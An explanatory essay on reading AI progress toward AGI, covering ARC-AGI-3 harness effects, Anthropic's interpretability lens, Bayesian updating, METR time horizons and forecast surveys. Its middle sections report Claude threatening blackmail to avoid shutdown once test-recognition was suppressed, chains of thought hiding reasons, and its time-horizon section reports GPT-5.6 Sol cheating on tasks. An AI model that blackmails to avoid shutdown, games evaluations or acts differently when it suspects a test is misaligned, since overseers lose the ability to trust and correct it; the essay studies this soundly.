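The gap between the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes mostly from memory. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. A late level in one of the public games takes about 50 moves, so a model could lose the record of how a level began before finishing it. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

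The table's top row suggests that the history matters at least as much as the hidden reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points.

The adapter's features are general ones that OpenAI also uses in its products, so the gap doesn't show that the adapter solved the games for the model. A scaffold can do much more than that. Researchers who had studied three of the public games built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0% on a different one. The foundation concludes that such a scaffold mainly measures the ingenuity of the people who built it.

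Astra's higher score, 99.9%, shows that the model can work out unfamiliar rules when it keeps a record of what it has seen and thought. Its lower score, 62.7%, shows that it does noticeably worse when it must decide for itself what to write down, which is also a useful skill for an agent that restarts with only its memory files. Comparisons with other models should use the lower score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement.

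Imitation is a poor explanation of that improvement. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so this result is direct evidence of progress towards AGI under the learning definition.

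ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and the result has limits. The games are small, their rules never vary, and each has a fixed way to win. The score is also based on the number of moves, regardless of how much thinking they took. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted. Practice on similar games could also have helped, as ARC Prize believes it did with the earlier puzzles. In its analysis, ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether Astra had such practice. If it did, part of the score reflects trained skill, though the private games were deliberately unlike the public ones.

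Moltbook's posts made news in the weeks before the best model scored 0.50% on games that ordinary people could work out in minutes. The harness probably lowered that score, but even tripling it would give only 1.5%. Models could therefore write like members of a society while they were nearly helpless at these games. Human-like conduct came well before this kind of ability, so it can't have been a reliable sign of it.

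### Looking inside the model

Birch's own response to gaming was to look below the surface behaviour, at how a system computes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic published in July, does something like this with Claude. Its method, the Jacobian lens, looks for the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later:

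lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here *h* is the list of numbers representing the model's state at one stage of processing. *J* is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in *h* on the model's final state. *W* converts that final state into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words, many of which the model never writes.

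Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports tests of whether these patterns affect the model's answers. The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list before the model answered 8, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions, the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

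The researchers then removed the strongest of these patterns throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

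One model can contain both a well-practised ability to continue text and a separate mechanism that it needs for multi-step reasoning. Observers of agents want to distinguish between the two. Researchers could remove the same internal patterns while an agent writes a forum post and while it repairs a program, and see which task is impaired more.

The results might not clearly separate ability from imitation, because convincing imitation seems to need some of the same machinery as reasoning. Without these patterns, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of an imaginary person's experience. The examples about legs and capitals also don't show how a model copes with something new. Internal evidence can reveal how a model reached an answer, but finding out how far its method extends requires unfamiliar tasks.

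Gurnee and colleagues call their lens approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Anthropic was also studying its own model, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

The same research shows why a chain of thought is an incomplete record. The researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence. If a model can do arithmetic without writing any of it down, it can also have a reason for acting that never appears in its chain of thought. METR's list of the reasons agents gave for attacking Hugging Face may therefore omit some of their actual reasons.

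The contents of a chain of thought can still be useful evidence. Gemini's colour code was good evidence of contamination because nothing in the prompt called for it. A statement that fits the expected story, such as an agent's complaint about its boss, is much weaker evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers who study LLMs have to worry that the model can detect the experiment, a problem Pfungst didn't have with Hans. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Anthropic concludes that the model's earlier good behaviour may have depended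 partly on recognising the test.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested affects some of the six tests more than others. Knowing that a game is a test doesn't tell a model how to win, so recognition can't explain a high score on ARC-AGI-3, although a model could deliberately do badly. Recognition is much more likely to distort tests of what an agent chooses to do. Imas and colleagues saw clear evidence in some of the agents' writing that they had recognised the study, and an agent that recognises a study of overwork may well write what the study seems to call for.

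One remedy, for researchers with access to the model's internals, is to switch off the relevant patterns. Another is to observe situations that nobody staged. If agents at an ordinary company announced a strike, the company's records would show how many documents they completed on the day of the strike and on the Monday before.

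## How much should human-like behaviour change a forecast of AGI?

If a company's records showed that its agents really had stopped work one Monday, a forecaster would still have to decide how much that should change a forecast of AGI. An event can be real and caused by the agents themselves but provide almost no evidence that AGI is near, because it would be about as likely if AGI were decades away.

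### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns this thought into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(observation | AGI is near) ÷ P(observation | AGI is not near)

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio of 5 multiplies the odds by five. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The usual mistake is to consider only the ratio's numerator, which is the probability of seeing human-like behaviour if AGI is near. Agents would very probably behave like people in that case, but this is no reason to raise a forecast if they would be just as likely to do so when AGI is far away.

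The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured them. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at 20%, and agents on a forum then start a mock religion. She thinks this had a 0.90 chance of happening if AGI arrives by 2039 and a 0.85 chance even if it doesn't, because chatbots could already write parody and the forum encouraged agents to post. She multiplies her odds of 0.25 by the ratio of these chances, 0.90 ÷ 0.85 or about 1.06, to get 0.265, which raises her forecast from 20% to about 21%.

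Now suppose a group of agents completes a months-long joint project without help. She gives this a 0.5 chance if AGI is near and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 1.25 and her forecast rises to about 56%.

Someone who finds the religion more impressive might choose 0.95 and 0.60, which would give 28%. To make the religion count as much as the project while keeping the 0.90, they would have to believe that it had only an 18% chance of appearing if AGI were not near. That is hard to believe, because the religion's text resembles much of what the models trained on.

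The rule also applies if the forecaster looks for a long unaided project and doesn't find one. The ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.9, and her forecast should fall from 20% to about 12%. Anyone who would treat finding such a project as strong evidence of AGI has to accept that not finding one is modest evidence against it.

### When people might have done it

The ratio of 5 assumes that the project really was unaided. Suppose there is a 55% chance that people would have produced the same appearance anyway, whether or not AGI is near. The two probabilities become:

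- if AGI is near, 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.775
- if AGI is not near, 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.595

The ratio drops from 5 to about 1.3, and the forecast reaches only about 25%. The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of suspicion.

| Chance that people would have produced it anyway | Likelihood ratio | A forecast of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 56% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 42% |
| 25% | 1.9 | 32% |
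| 55% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 21% |

Even a 10% chance of human involvement weakens the evidence considerably. If AGI is not near, real projects of this kind are rare, so human involvement would account for about half of the apparent ones. Finding out who did the work can therefore be more informative than finding a more spectacular example.

The 55% resembles Ning Li's figure for Moltbook, but his figure can't be applied to a particular case. Investigators traced the messages in the Hugging Face attack to agents, so the suspicion that people wrote them is close to zero. Tests such as changing the rules of a task affect the other part of the calculation, because an agent that only imitates is less likely to pass them.

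### Striking posts and copied agents

People also see a very unrepresentative sample of what agents do. Suppose a forum receives 43,000 posts a day, which is the right order of magnitude for Moltbook's first month, and one post in 10,000 is odd enough to go viral. About four such posts will appear every day.

Suppose also that agents would write odd posts twice as often if AGI were near. Finding that a randomly chosen post was odd would then have a likelihood ratio of 2. But readers see the posts that other people share, so they learn only that at least one odd post appeared. If odd posts occur at random, the chance of at least one on any given day is 98.6% at the lower rate and 99.98% at the higher one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.01, so a screenshot of an odd post is almost no evidence that AGI is near.

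Counting the posts would recover the lost information. If the agents wrote them independently, nine odd posts in a day would be about seven times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

They usually don't. If a hundred agents each founded a mock religion, and the forecaster multiplied her odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.85 for each of them, her forecast would climb from 20% to 99%. The error is to treat each religion as news. For the second one, the correct ratio is

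P(second religion | first religion, AGI is near) ÷ P(second religion | first religion, AGI is not near)

Once one agent has founded a religion, another agent with the same model and similar instructions will probably do so too, whether AGI is near or far. The ratio for the second religion is therefore close to 1, and the forecast would still be little more than 21% after a hundred such religions. Similar behaviour by agents running on different companies' models is somewhat better evidence, but those models were trained on much of the same web text, and agents on a forum can read one another's posts.

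### Earlier alarms

Human-like behaviour by machines has caused excitement before:

- ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, found people confiding in the program in the 1960s. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it.
- In 2017, news stories claimed that Facebook had shut down two bots because they had invented a language. The bots were learning to bargain, nothing in their reward favoured good English, and the researchers changed the set-up to keep them to it.
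- In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him.
- In the "Gibberlink" video of 2025, two voice agents switched from English to beeps, as their instructions told them to.

These episodes help estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely such reactions are when AGI is not near. People found a machine's conversation convincing in the 1960s, when AGI was not near, so such reactions are fairly common without it. The 2022 and 2025 episodes are too recent for us to know whether AGI was near at the time, at least for a forecast that runs to 2039.

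Four examples chosen because they look foolish in hindsight can't provide a proper base rate, and they don't show how fast the technology was improving. ChatGPT came out about five months after Lemoine's claims, and anyone who had concluded from that affair that language models would make little progress would have been badly wrong.

### Time horizons

Professional forecasters rely much more on measured ability, and METR's time horizons have been the most influential measure. METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

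P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail.

The same curve gives a shorter horizon when the required success rate is higher. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%.

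A 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run for 16 hours, or that it can do any job a person can finish in that time. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and security. They are well specified, and a program can score them. The human times are for people new to the project, who are slower than colleagues who know it well. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

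Performance also varies a lot around the average. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

In 2026 the models began to outgrow the test. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, so estimates in that range depend on very few results. Then GPT-5.6 Sol made matters worse by cheating on some tasks. METR published three estimates of its 50% horizon from the same set of runs:

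| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A forecaster who used the first would think the model slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, while one who used the last would think it had jumped years ahead of schedule. Which figure to use depends on what the time horizon is for. An agent that finds a way around a test has shown some ability, but it hasn't shown that it can do the work the test was meant to represent.

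METR's method also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for these systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation was close to what METR assumes. Since the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, the correction probably matters more for the early part of the chart than for its recent trend.

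The human times are also uncertain, particularly for tasks that few people attempted or that nobody finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The trend therefore deserves more trust than any one model's score. Even the trend could be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

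METR extended the test in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on work that a program can check carries over to work that it can't.

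### What the horizons leave open

Forecasters disagree sharply about that question. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon will be years or even decades, and the 90% horizon will be hours or days. One model's horizon can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on the reliability required.

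Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts are misleading about ordinary work. He compares forecasts based on METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He attributes the gap to test designers choosing tasks with a clear right answer, when real work is messier. This is a serious objection to reading the horizon as a measure of everything an office does, but a weaker one to the claim that AI is improving quickly at the software work that goes into building better AI.

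METR reported evidence on that claim on 5 November, from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had been improving on an index of benchmark scores about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, though people remained in control of it. If AI speeds up AI research, every later milestone will come sooner, so METR's report bears on AGI much more directly than anything on Moltbook does.

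It has weaknesses too. The index is Anthropic's own version, and it covers benchmarks. Staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR got that figure from informal polls and interviews. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down, as the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

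Zvi writes that the report led many people to expect AGI sooner, but that he changed his view only slightly because he had already expected the result. Both reactions can be reasonable, because someone who already believed that AI was speeding up the research had less to learn from a report confirming it. Similarly, the second mock religion adds little evidence to the first.

### Current forecasts

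Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed models of AI progress, mainly forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI system reaches this milestone when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli moved his by a similar amount.

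The AI Futures Project originally used METR's coding horizons to model how much more computing power and research the milestone would take. In its next update, the group reported better modelling and evidence but only slightly shorter timelines (AI Futures Project, 2026). The milestone concerns one profession, so reaching it would not by itself meet any usual definition of AGI, although the group expects progress to speed up afterwards.

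The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. It uses a strict form of the professional definition. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked respondents whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert, answering in April and May, gave an 80% chance that this happens and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

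Newspapers tend to quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying the medians, which is only a rough guide, gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, the starting point of the example with the mock religion. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

The panel's record on shorter-term questions suggests it may be too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes was published on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert did not expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would go from 1.5 to 8 hours in about ten months, so the experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown.

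Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two well-known questions, one on "weakly general AI" and one on "general AI". The first requires a single system to pass a typed Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second includes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine, according to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. This definition is narrower than the institute's in most ways, but it adds physical work, since the system must also be able to direct a robot in assembling a model car.

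| Forecast | Latest median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028, since moved slightly earlier | Early 2026 |
| AGI (institute's experts) | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AGI (institute's superforecasters) | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | November 2030 | October 2026 |

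Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in definition. Someone could consistently expect software companies to stop needing programmers in 2028 and still expect some profession, such as trial law, to need people for another twenty years. The rest comes from disagreement about whether the trends will last. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five kinds of expert and concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

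### Did Moltbook move the forecasts?

In the published explanations above, none of these forecasters cites agents' forums, religions or conversations as a reason for their forecasts. METR measures single agents on technical tasks. The AI Futures Project cites coding ability and the pace of research to explain its dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about three months after Moltbook's launch, and its summary doesn't mention such behaviour, though individual panellists may have considered it.

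Such behaviour could still affect forecasts indirectly. One AI Futures Project forecaster, explaining why the project's forecasters disagree, guesses that the biggest remaining factor is "a pure vibes-level difference" over where progress in coding agents is leading. A few weeks of startling screenshots could easily shift that kind of impression, even if no forecaster had decided to treat them as evidence.

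On Metaculus, anyone can suggest "key factors" for a question and vote on them. Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In October 2025, its key factors included a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, with 22, and reliable agents that could work through more than 50 steps, with one. These votes are a poor guide to what moved the forecasts.

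The medians may seem a better guide because they can be compared before and after Moltbook's launch on 28 January 2026. The February and March values come from pages saved by the Longterm Wiki.

| Date | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | Not recorded | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | Not recorded | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
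| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

These movements don't establish a cause. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later while the other median moved four months earlier, so Moltbook making forecasters expect AGI sooner would explain only one of the two changes. The move to a later date may not reflect a change of mind, since the median was about two years away in both October and June. If forecasters learn nothing new and the event doesn't happen, the expected date can slip by a month every month.

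Both medians then shifted to much earlier dates between June and October. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and the Hugging Face attack became public in those months, and several new models came out. The attack is the clearest known case of large-scale cooperation between agents, so it could have influenced some forecasters, but its effect can't be separated from that of the scores using the medians alone. The group of forecasters may also have changed by then.

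In the October figures, forecasters also put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some may have thought that an existing system met the conditions and only needed testing, and others may not have updated their forecasts. Metaculus forecasts have been too early before. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the same question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. Moltbook appeared in January 2026, but the question stayed open.

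### The best case for counting it

One reason to still include agents' behaviour in a forecast is that it can be a sign of deployment. Thousands of people gave OpenClaw agents access to their files, accounts and phones within a few months, which they would hardly have done if the agents had been useless. Wide use brings in revenue that pays for the computing power behind the next models. But a forecaster can look up revenue and usage directly. Once she knows how much people pay for agents and what work they give them, learning that the agents also have a forum should barely change her estimate.

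The Metaculus questions give a different reason to count human-like behaviour as evidence, because both require a system to pass a Turing test. Human-like conversation is therefore part of how they define AGI, and evidence of it counts directly. But a forum post is a weak substitute for the test, because no judge is questioning its author.

Cooperation is the strongest reason to change a forecast, because METR's time horizons don't measure it. METR chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and it gives each one to a single agent. A forecaster who looked only at time horizons could miss a large improvement in what groups of agents can do. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised may have been an early example of such an improvement.

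Suppose someone showed that teams of agents beat the best single agent in several unrelated fields, with the same tools and computing budget. Again as an illustration, say this has a 0.4 chance of happening when AGI is near and 0.15 when it isn't. The ratio is about 2.7, which raises a forecast of 20% to 40%, a much larger change than any forum post could justify.

The forecaster would have to avoid counting the same skill twice, though. The agents that ported Bun succeeded largely because each was a good programmer, and a long time horizon had already shown that models like theirs could program. If she had raised her forecast because of the time horizon, she should raise it again only to the extent that the team did better than she expected from its members' individual abilities.
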